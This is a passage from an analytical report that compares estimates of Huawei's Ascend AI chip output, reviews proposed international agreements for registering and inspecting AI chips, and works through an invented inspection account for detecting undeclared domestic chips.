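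Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Assuming yields they called conservative, they expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies per month. This looks like a slip for "per year", since 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of that size, even if none are defective.

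Their count of finished chips is much lower because memory limited production. They counted 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. For 2026, they thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs if it had enough memory for every die, and about 300,000 if it had to rely on Chinese memory. Factory capacity therefore gave them a very loose upper limit on the number of finished chips.

McGuire reports SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 quite differently, as up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. He may have used another of the firm's estimates. But 1.5 million is also the total number of 910C and 910B chips that Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could supply dies for. Those chips would need about 2.5 million dies, since a 910C uses two and a 910B uses one. The figure in their article closest to his count of finished chips is a forecast for 2026.

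Capacity models also need an assumption about how much of SMIC's output goes to AI chips, and a new American rule has made that harder to judge. Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could give more wafers to AI because other Chinese companies had their phone chips made at TSMC in Taiwan. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts such foreign production, as 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) explains. Foreign factories could previously clear a Chinese-designed commercial chip themselves by checking that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Designers of chips at 16 nanometres and below now need either a BIS ruling that the chip is uncontrolled or a licence. Some will look for a Chinese factory instead, and those that need SMIC's most advanced lines will compete with Huawei for wafers.

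### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

Even a perfect estimate of production in China's factories would have missed a large part of Huawei's supply, because TSMC made it in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite the American rules of 2020, and McGuire dates their manufacture to 2023 and 2024.

Huawei got these dies from TSMC by having other companies place the orders. Epoch AI names Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that it describes as a shell company, and estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through it in 2024. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. At 80 dies to a wafer, 2.9 million dies would take at least 36,000 wafers. TSMC recorded all of these sales, but under other companies' names.

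Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, although an inspector who read only the label would have recorded a Chinese chip. In a teardown, a laboratory opens the package, measures and photographs the dies, and compares their fine structure with that of chips from known factories.

A teardown identifies the parts in one sample, but estimating how many more exist requires other evidence, such as orders and shipments. The model name also does not reliably identify the die's manufacturer. Photographs had suggested that SMIC made the 910B, but Patel and colleagues say that the TSMC dies fit both the 910B and the 910C, so two chips sold under the same name may come from different factories.

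How many of these chips SMIC made, if any, is still in dispute. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made the great majority of the dies in Huawei's 910Bs and 910Cs, perhaps all of them. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped by Huawei in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. Those chips needed at most about 2.2 million dies, or 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, and TSMC could have supplied all of those dies. Patel and colleagues nevertheless include SMIC dies in their count. Teardowns of a random sample of Ascends from those years would be a good way to find out who is right.

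Estimates of "Chinese production" depend on whether they count chips that Chinese companies assemble from foreign parts. A 910C that Huawei assembled in 2025 from a Taiwanese die and Korean memory adds one chip to China's stock, but it isn't evidence of what SMIC can make. If Kessler's officials counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, that would explain part of the gap between their figure and SemiAnalysis's. The officials did not publish a method, so this is a guess.

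### Starting from the memory

The second method relies on the part that runs out first:

accelerators = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

The US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took full effect at the end of December 2024, four weeks after they were announced. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China during those four weeks. They estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

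Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks and estimates how many were left at the beginning of 2026. It assumes that 80 per cent, or 10.4 million, reached Huawei, and that a fifth of the packages fail. By its figures, Huawei produced 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each, in late 2024 and 2025. Allowing for failures, that would have used 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

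For the whole of 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascend chips, in four groups:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower and more plentiful memory in place of HBM
- 430,000 of the 910C, from the remaining stockpile and memory that smugglers brought in during 2025
- 240,000 of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, using HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC
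- 80,000 of the 950DT using smuggled HBM

The first group, 750,000 chips, is half the total and does not depend on HBM supply. That figure comes from a Huawei shipping plan reported by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI infers the type of memory from the chip's low bandwidth and from a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM. It finds some support for the total in a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Both reported figures describe Huawei's plans, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate measurements would be.

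The 950PR also shows how a count based on the scarcest part can be wrong. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR around slower memory and intended it for processing users' prompts, a stage at which memory speed matters less. HBM sales limit only the number of accelerators that use HBM, and a maker under enough pressure can build ones that use other memory.

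The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest input. Epoch AI bases it on the revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It counts any revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the alleged scheme, thought by September 2025 that it had stopped, though they did not rule out other smuggling routes.

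The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is also in doubt because those chips would need nearly a million working stacks, four per chip, and Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume. He also reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the source. If he is right, either Huawei made fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI estimates, or it got more of their memory from stockpiles and smugglers. A teardown of a few dozen 950DTs from different months would help resolve this too.

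Epoch AI uses the same method to project Huawei's output through 2028. Using SemiAnalysis's figures, it expects CXMT to raise its monthly HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It also expects CXMT to sell between 65 and 75 per cent of its HBM to Huawei. Huawei would then make just under a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese-made HBM alone, around 1 per cent of what Nvidia could make. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's.

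### Starting from money and orders

The third method divides revenue by price. Press reports put Huawei's expected 2026 revenue from AI chips at $12 billion, but choosing a price is difficult. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), citing Reuters, gives about 60,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) for a 950PR at the start of the year and more than 80,000 yuan (roughly $12,000) by October. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT. Revenue of $12 billion would mean 1.33 million chips at $9,000 each, or 600,000 at $20,000.

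Revenue is also a check on estimates made in other ways. Epoch AI's estimated 750,000 950PRs would bring in $6.75 billion at the January price. Its 320,000 950DTs would bring in another $5.1 billion at $16,000 each, the price implied by a large order reported in September. Together, they would account for almost all of the $12 billion Huawei expects, leaving next to nothing for 430,000 910Cs. Either Huawei will earn more than it expected, which is quite possible after such price rises, or it will deliver fewer chips in 2026 than Epoch AI thinks it will make. Chips finished in December and sold in January would also widen the gap between production and deliveries. If Huawei counts the sale of a whole server as AI chip revenue, the $12 billion covers even fewer chips.

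AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, at an estimated $2.56 billion. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* attributes the number of chips to Bloomberg. The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

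But Huawei may deliver chips long after a buyer orders them. Some companies that turned to Ascend chips in the autumn of 2026 face delivery dates in the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. Adding up orders during a shortage would therefore overstate production, even more so if nervous buyers order more than they need.

Reports of finished installations are firmer. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes", large systems in which many chips work as one. If each is the standard version with 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. The deployment figure is Huawei's own and covers more than one year, but the chip total is hard to reconcile with Kessler's ceiling unless many of the chips were made in other years.

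### Shipments, and the makers other than Huawei

Market researchers such as IDC count sales. IDC found that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Shipments in the first half of 2025 therefore exceeded Kessler's estimate for all of that year. If first-half shipments in 2026 roughly match production, Huawei would have to make about 930,000 in the second half to reach Epoch AI's 1.5 million for 2026. That would be fast, but not absurd with the 950DT arriving in August.

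IDC put all shipments in China for the half-year at 2.008 million. Nvidia had 34 per cent and Huawei 28. The shares of the next four convert to these rough numbers:

| Maker | Share of shipments | Approximate units, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | 60,000 |

Together these four shipped about two thirds as many chips as Huawei, so counting only Huawei's Ascend chips would leave out a good deal of China's production, though how much is uncertain. 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%* cites an IDC figure of about 64 per cent of the market for all Chinese makers, 17 points more than Huawei and these four combined. IDC tracks 11 Chinese chipmakers. If none of the other six outsold Hygon, nearly all of them would have had to sell as many chips as Hygon to make up the 17 points, which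 seems unlikely, so the 64 per cent may include companies outside the 11.

Totals for the whole market have the same problem with scope. IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards in 2025, 1.65 million of them from Chinese makers, and expects growth of 19 per cent in 2026, which would bring the total to about 4.8 million. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cites a TrendForce forecast of 5 million "high-end" AI chips in 2026, up 83 per cent. That growth rate implies only 2.7 million in 2025, over a million fewer than IDC counted, so the two firms must be counting different things even though their totals for 2026 are close. A count of cards can also differ from a count of chips, because one of Huawei's older cards carries four chips.

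Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in the autumn that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the data Huawei could gather. 虎嗅网 notes that he did not give a market share or a method, and Xu said that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. His claim and IDC's ranking could both be correct, because he spoke several months after IDC's count ended. IDC did not say whether its Nvidia figure included smuggled chips.

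### The estimates in one unit

Converting every estimate to finished accelerators, and then to H100-equivalents, removes some of the disagreement and makes the remaining differences easier to see. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak rate of arithmetic. On that measure, a 950 equals about half an H100, and Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C equals about 0.8. The conversions below use those values, with a 910B counted as half a 910C and an assumed two dies per package for the 2026 target.

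| Estimate for Huawei | As published | Finished accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, 2025 | up to 200,000 chips | up to 200,000 | up to 160,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, 2025 | 300,000–400,000 chips | 300,000–400,000 | 240,000–320,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 805,000 units | 805,000 | about 580,000 |
| Reported Huawei target, 2026 | up to 1.6 million dies | up to 800,000 | up to 400,000–640,000 |
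| Expected revenue, 2026 | $12 billion | 600,000–1.33 million | 300,000–670,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million units | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | 572,000 accelerators | 572,000 | 290,000–460,000 |

For 2026, the estimate of 1.5 million chips is about twice the target of 1.6 million dies when both are counted in finished accelerators. The different units make the figures look nearly equal. Part of the difference may be real growth in Huawei's plans, since the target is older.

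For 2025, converting the estimates to the same unit barely narrows the gap. Kessler's estimate and that of Patel and colleagues both refer to finished chips, yet they differ by a factor of four. Epoch AI's estimate is 800,000, but it shares some of SemiAnalysis's memory figures, so its agreement with the higher estimate is weaker evidence than it appears. IDC's shipment figures are better evidence against Kessler's lower number. But nobody outside Huawei has a count that would settle the question, and several of the people estimating have a stake in the answer. Kessler was defending export controls that he administered. McGuire argues for keeping the controls, and Patel and colleagues argue for tightening those on memory. Huawei wants customers to believe it can deliver.

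Most of this uncertainty has little effect on comparisons with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which makes Huawei's 880,000 a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or 6 per cent at the top of the range. McGuire got similar shares, under 3 per cent assuming a million Huawei chips and about 4 per cent assuming two million. A difference of a million chips hardly matters to someone asking whether Huawei is catching up, but it leaves a very large gap in the count for someone trying to account for every chip in China.

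H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure. Peak arithmetic is only part of what makes a chip useful, so the same 950DT can count as half an H100 or as more than one, depending on the workload. It has about half the H100's arithmetic rate but comparable memory bandwidth, which matters more when a model is writing its answer. DeepSeek has published results that put the 950DT at 30 to 40 per cent of Nvidia's B200 when running a model. 聯合新聞網 reports that Chinese media compared these results with public test data and placed the chip slightly above the H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory. DeepSeek had tuned its software for the Ascend, so other users may get worse results. The weakness of Huawei's software could also make the chip less useful for training. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and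 went back to Nvidia.

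## How proposed AI agreements would count chips made inside a country

Outsiders would depend far less on estimates if China's chipmakers had to declare their output and let inspectors check it. Researchers have been designing such international agreements since 2023. No state has tried one, so claims about how well they would work are based on engineering judgement and the record of nuclear arms control.

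### From a directory of owners to a draft treaty

Most later designs come from two 2023 papers. Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners. Baker (2023), in an annex to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, described how inspectors could check a country's account of its AI chips. States would report every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory to an international organisation, including its location, specifications and unique identifier, as well as the machines that make such chips. Baker meant the annex to show that methods from nuclear treaties could be adapted to chips, and did not recommend it as policy.

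Baker takes from Shavit the idea of checking a directory by random sample. Leaving aside how often the check is repeated, the sample size is:

chips to examine = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

If a country declared 3 million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them, inspectors who looked for a random sample of about 690 would have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that chips were missing. But they draw the sample from declared identifiers, so even a very large sample can't include an accelerator that its maker never declared.

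Later proposals extend the checks back to the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) combines a registry of owners and locations with inspections of chip factories and a documented chain of custody, in which firms record each transfer and storage of a component. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Most of these layers are for finding out what chips are doing. To find out whether any are missing, the paper proposes checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction.

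The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition with a technical body to run inspections. Article V would require registers of chips, and Article VI would require monitoring of their production.

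| | Who has duties | Identifier | Chips made earlier | If a factory refuses inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Every state that joins | The state ensures each chip has one, and an international organisation holds the list | States declare them like new ones | Other states can seek a challenge inspection, but the annex sets no penalty |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip factories and data centres in member states | Inspectors check it against a central registry | Owners report them, and intelligence agencies look for the rest | Enforcement is outside the report's scope |
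| Baker and colleagues | Owners and users of large amounts of AI computing power | Useful but not essential | Inspectors may be able to verify many afterwards | Inspectors may presume a violation |
| Scher and colleagues | Every member state, as producer and as exporter | Existing numbers go into a register that the technical body holds | States register and gather them within 120 days | Production stops |

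Baker and Scher each worked on two of the four designs, and the later papers cite the earlier ones. The designs are therefore not independent, and their use of the same method is weak evidence that it would work.

### Whose duty, and whose number

All four would cover a chip that a Chinese company makes and sells inside China, which American export licensing does not.

The proposed AI agreements cover marking in less detail than the UN small-arms agreements do, partly because AI chips usually have serial numbers already. Only Baker's proposal makes the state responsible for ensuring that each chip has an identifier. Article V of the draft treaty calls for the location, type and quantity of chips, along with "serial or other unique identifiers where available". The manufacturer would keep numbering its chips, and the technical body would receive a copy of the list, which foreign inquirers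 now lack.

The phrase "serial or other unique identifiers" is ambiguous. Cards, packages and dies can each have their own identifiers, so two honest governments could submit registers that count different things. An agreement would have to define the unit, presumably the finished package, and specify which identifiers belong to it for each chip model. Baker and colleagues point out that declaring individual chips makes checking easier but is not strictly necessary.

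### One production line, from wafer to server

Suppose a Chinese factory accepts everything in Baker's annex and in Articles V and VI. It starts work on 1,000 wafers, each with room for 80 large dies. Half the dies work, each accelerator needs two working dies, and a fifth of the packages fail in assembly. The wafers should yield 16,000 accelerators, enough for 2,000 servers with eight accelerators each.

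The factory declares its machines and reports how many wafers it starts processing. Instruments on the machines or their power supply count the wafers independently, and inspectors compare the total with the factory's purchases of materials. If the factory starts 1,100 wafers but reports 1,000, the discrepancy should first show up at this stage. The factory might instead put an undeclared machine in a closed-off room. Inspectors would look for one by checking the building against its declared plans and tracking sales of chipmaking machines.

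The factory now has 80,000 dies, and testing shows that 40,000 of them work. If it reports only 36,000 working dies, it has 4,000 undeclared ones, and the wafer count is still correct. Inspectors could catch this by seeing the test results or by watching the factory destroy its rejects. Article V treats defective chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Scher and colleagues leave the definitions to an annex not yet written, so it is unclear whether a bare die already counts as a chip.

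The hidden dies are enough for 2,000 packages. If each package needs eight stacks of HBM, the factory must obtain 16,000 stacks beyond what its declared output requires. Article VI also covers HBM production, so the extra stacks should show up in the memory maker's figures. This check fails for accelerators that use ordinary memory, as Huawei's 950PR probably does. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. If the annex relied on that feature, it would probably miss the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output.

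Baker proposes that inspectors permanently watch the exits of chip factories. The precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors monitored the perimeter of former missile plants. They could weigh any vehicle big enough to hold a missile, and X-ray some of them. An AI accelerator fits in a briefcase, so inspectors would have to check people and parcels as well as lorries.

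**Transfer and installation.** The government gives the technical body at least 14 days' notice before any chips move, and inspectors may watch the move. When the servers reach a declared data centre, the government adds them to its register, which it must update at least every 90 days. Inspectors there count the chips in the server rooms and compare a selection of identifiers with the register. An accelerator built from hidden dies would not appear in the register, unless its maker had given it the identifier of a registered chip elsewhere.

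An unrecorded chip from this line would therefore most likely be detected during manufacturing. Detection is weakest at the testing stage, where it depends on yield figures that chipmakers guard closely. After assembly losses, the 4,000 hidden dies would produce 1,600 accelerators. If each were as powerful as Huawei's 910C, together they would equal about 1,280 H100s, or 80 times the largest cluster the draft treaty allows without monitoring.

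A chip made in an undeclared factory would not pass through any of these points. Inspectors would come across it only if its owner installed it in a data centre they visit.

### Chips made before the agreement

Baker's reasoning doesn't account for chips made before an agreement starts. He argues that a chip at an undeclared location must have been produced secretly or moved from a declared location, and he lists ways to detect both. But an Ascend chip that Huawei sold openly in 2025 could be at an undeclared location simply because its owner left it out of the first declaration. Baker claims at least five layers of defence against hidden chips, two of which are meant to catch chips on their way to a hidden site. For an older chip, that leaves informants and ways of finding the site, such as satellite images and inspections.

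Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that starting would be difficult, because millions of AI chips already exist and, as far as they know, no one has tracked them centrally. They think political will, new laws and the small number of companies making the chips could help locate a significant fraction. They urge governments to start tracking chips before any agreement exists. Baker and colleagues say only that existing chips "would be a challenge" and that inspectors could perhaps verify many of them after the fact.

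Article V of the draft treaty would require each state, within 120 days, to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely. Sixteen H100-equivalents is about 20 of Huawei's 910C chips, and the draft lists the 384-chip CloudMatrix system as an example of a covered cluster.

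The limit is low enough to be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites of 100,000 chips easily and sites of 10,000 without much more difficulty. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. They suggest states could begin with the largest sites and work down, though this would give a government more time to hide the smaller ones.

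Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips are worth counting even if new production soon dwarfs them, as sceptics expect, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject a purely voluntary register, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Both arguments are sound if the aim is to stop anyone from training a dangerous model in secret. An agreement meant only to estimate how much computing power each side had could leave more chips uncounted.

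### A factory that keeps inspectors out

If a state refuses to cooperate, Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that it has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. They list possible responses, from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attacks, but leave the choice to governments.

More specifically, Article VI requires a factory without tracking in place to stop making AI chips until the technical body declares the arrangements acceptable. But the United States and China would each be able to veto that body's decisions. China could veto a decision to class one of its factories as an AI chip plant, which would exempt the factory from the rule, and the United States could veto the restart of a Chinese factory that had since satisfied the inspectors.

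The factory also has to be shut, and in practice the host government has to do it. If it refuses, the violation is open. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring can't prevent open violations and rely on diplomacy and sanctions, followed if necessary by action to disrupt the country's AI development. Governments would have the same means without the treaty, but with it they would have firmer evidence to act on.

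### Whether there are few enough factories

Each proposal depends on chip production being concentrated. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that most AI chips are made with a process that perhaps two or three plants can run. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China is mentioned briefly as an exception, with an emerging supply chain that makes "some notable AI chips".

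The assumption is fairly plausible given the number of factories involved. SMIC reports fewer than 20 modern plants of all kinds, according to Baker. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and made about 2,900 inspections in a year. Adding China's chip factories would not overwhelm an inspectorate of that size.

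A second benefit of concentration is that when a factory depends on foreign machines and memory, outsiders can check its output against its suppliers' sales. Baker's main ways of detecting a secret factory include watching those sales for unexplained purchases. If the toolmakers and memory makers are Chinese too, outsiders lose this check because the records that would expose an undeclared factory are also in China. Tracking EUV machines would not reveal a plant that uses older equipment, as Chinese chipmakers have had to do under export controls. Scher and Thiergart think tracking EUV machines could prevent covert production for years, depending on whether other ways of making chips become viable.

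An agreement could deal with this by putting duties on toolmakers, the companies that make chipmaking machines. Baker would have states declare these machines. Article VI is much stricter. Any sale of such machines, even inside one country, would need the consent of both the United States and China. A Chinese toolmaker could not deliver to SMIC without US consent, and American toolmakers would likewise need China's. Article VIII would also restrict research into better ways of making AI chips. These rules apply equally to both countries, but they would hold China's chip industry roughly where it is while it is trying to catch up. China seems unlikely to accept that unless it fears superintelligence as much as Scher and colleagues do.

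An agreement that began by watching TSMC and SMIC's known plants would share a weakness with an earlier IAEA system, which concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments strengthened the rules only afterwards. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems of nuclear arms control.

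### Trade secrets and military sites

The yield may be the most sensitive figure in the account for a chipmaker. Baker's replies on secrecy mostly concern data centres. He notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. He also hopes that engineers will develop ways to inspect a chip without exposing the data on it. The nuclear precedents are good evidence that governments will reveal locations, but they are less relevant to production data that a competitor could use, and Baker offers no reply in the annex to that concern. He acknowledges in a footnote that inspecting chipmaking machines might raise stronger concerns about information security than inspecting chips.

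Baker and colleagues argue that a list of who owns which chips is less sensitive than a record of what the chips are doing, and that the technology they propose for protecting the record could also protect the list. But one layer of their proposal, security features inside the chip, would require much more disclosure for domestic chips, because an American inspector would have little reason to trust Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips. They suggest extensive disclosure of the chip's design, along with physical checks that the chip matches it. Separate monitoring devices that both sides have examined would avoid much of that problem.

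Armed forces and intelligence agencies have further reasons to keep inspectors away. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but Article V has no military exemption from the register. They concede that different rules for different sites could look unfair. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities. That advice is of little use for sites armies have already built, and a government that wanted to hide chips would have good reason to ignore it.

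### Unequal disclosure, and states that stay out

The same form would reveal more about China than about the United States. Beijing would learn less from an American declaration because Nvidia publishes its revenue and foreign analysts follow TSMC's output closely. From a Chinese declaration, Washington would learn how many Ascends exist and perhaps how well SMIC's process works, which American officials have been trying to find out in order to enforce export controls. Much of the production of America's chips also takes place in Taiwan, which could not easily sign an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

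The draft treaty does offer China a substantial benefit in return, a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members. This would reverse much of current American policy towards China. Scher and colleagues treat access to chips as a reason for states in general to join. That access would help Chinese AI companies considerably while Huawei's chips are scarce, but it would matter less to a government that has spent a decade trying not to depend on foreign suppliers.

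Members would respond to states that refuse to join mainly by restricting their access to computing power. They would normally not sell these states AI chips or the machines to make them, and could stop renting them computing power. Baker and colleagues similarly propose using export controls to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries, alongside dialogue and the threat of sanctions. These restrictions work on a country that has to import, but they do little to one that already makes its own machines, memory and processors, and they give other countries a reason to try to make their own. Scher and Thiergart raise a related concern that export controls might speed up the development of China's own chip industry.

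None of this would make up for China's absence. Scher and colleagues say no agreement would be viable without both China and the United States, so their text doesn't provide for outsiders to count Chinese chips without China's consent.

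## A worked stock account that includes undeclared domestic chips

If a country with its own AI chip industry did admit inspectors, they would have to judge whether its declaration added up. The following example shows how they might do this for one year. Its figures are invented round numbers and don't describe China or any other real country.

### One year's production, counted twice

The state declares that its factories finished 600,000 accelerators during the year, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Inspectors know of one factory that makes the dies. They counted 50,000 wafers going into it, each with room for 80 dies. They assume that 40 per cent of the dies work and that 90 per cent of the packages survive assembly:

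50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 40% = 1.6 million working dies

1.6 million dies ÷ 2 per package × 90% = 720,000 accelerators

The residual is therefore 120,000, a sixth of the expected output. It depends heavily on the die yield, which the inspectors know only to be between 30 and 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, the factory could have supplied 540,000 accelerators, and at 50 per cent, 900,000, so the residual could be anywhere from −60,000 to +300,000. A negative residual would mean that the state had declared more chips than the factory could have made. The inspectors therefore cannot tell from the wafer count whether the declaration is honest or leaves out as many as 300,000 chips.

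The inspectors also have records showing that the packaging plant received 6.4 million HBM stacks:

6.4 million stacks ÷ 8 per package × 90% = 720,000 accelerators

This calculation gives the same answer without using the die yield. If the result is accurate to within 5 per cent, the plant finished between 684,000 and 756,000 accelerators.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected output | Declared | Residual |
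|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, with 30–50% die yield | 540,000–900,000 | 600,000 | −60,000 to +300,000 |
| Memory, accurate to ±5% | 684,000–756,000 | 600,000 | 84,000 to 156,000 |

Measurement error can't explain even the low end of the second residual. If each accelerator equals 0.6 of an Nvidia H100, the missing chips equal 50,000 to 94,000 H100-equivalents. The 0.6 figure lies between the values for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C in the quarterly chip sales table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the Costs of AI Chip Production*.

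Together, the two counts also give a minimum yield. If the plant used all 6.4 million stacks, at least 38 per cent of the dies must have worked. A state that wanted to keep its yield secret would therefore have a reason to withhold one of the counts.

A 5 per cent margin is hard to meet because it has to cover errors in both the memory records and the packaging yield. Even with a perfect count of stacks, inspectors would need to know that between 85.5 and 94.5 per cent of packages survived. International records of this kind do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart propose that intelligence agencies and an international body track the main parts of the chip supply chain. They rate this as moderately feasible within one to three years, but leave the details to future work.

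### How the account could go wrong

Suppose smugglers bring in another 960,000 HBM stacks. With the same packaging yield, the plant can build 108,000 more accelerators, but the recorded memory still implies 720,000. The state could declare 720,000, keep the other 108,000 and show a residual of zero. The wafer count would not expose the undeclared accelerators, because making 828,000 would take a die yield of 46 per cent, which the inspectors consider possible.

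Unrecorded imports of finished chips would similarly distort another part of the account. Epoch AI's *Chip Smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The width of that interval is many times the whole residual in the example.

Reporting a false yield is an easier way to deceive inspectors who rely on the wafer count. If the factory reports that a third of its dies work instead of 40 per cent, expected output falls to the declared 600,000. Inspectors could respond by asking to see the scrap. The lower yield implies about 270,000 more rejected dies, and the factory would have to show them or explain why they are missing.

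The memory count does not depend on the die yield, but the plant could lie about its packaging yield. If it claimed that only 75 per cent of packages survived, the memory residual would also disappear. It would then need to show 200,000 failed packages when it had only 80,000. Each failed package contains two dies and eight memory stacks, so the missing 120,000 would be difficult to fake as long as the plant had to keep its scrap until inspectors counted it.

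The residual could also have an innocent explanation. About 1.07 million unused stacks in a warehouse would account for all of it, and inspectors could count them. So would a two-month delay between finishing chips and declaring them, since the plant finishes about 60,000 a month. Such delays are normal in the industry. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its estimates of chip ownership, notes that installing delivered chips can take weeks or months and that Nvidia had inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. An agreement would avoid much of this confusion by requiring the state to declare chips as they leave the packaging plant and having inspectors count unused memory and unfinished packages on the same day.

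### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants call this kind of residual "material unaccounted for". It is the amount a plant's books show it should hold, minus the amount measured there. A plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid rarely gets exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material stays in the pipes. So before inspectors treat the figure as a sign of diversion, they compare it with the error they would expect if nothing had been diverted.

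To apply the same test to the example, suppose the 30 to 50 per cent range covers 95 per cent of the likely yields and the errors follow a normal distribution. Inspectors who relied on the wafer count would find a residual of 120,000 or more in about one year in eleven, even if the state were honest. If the 5 per cent memory margin is defined in the same way, an honest state would almost never produce so large a residual.

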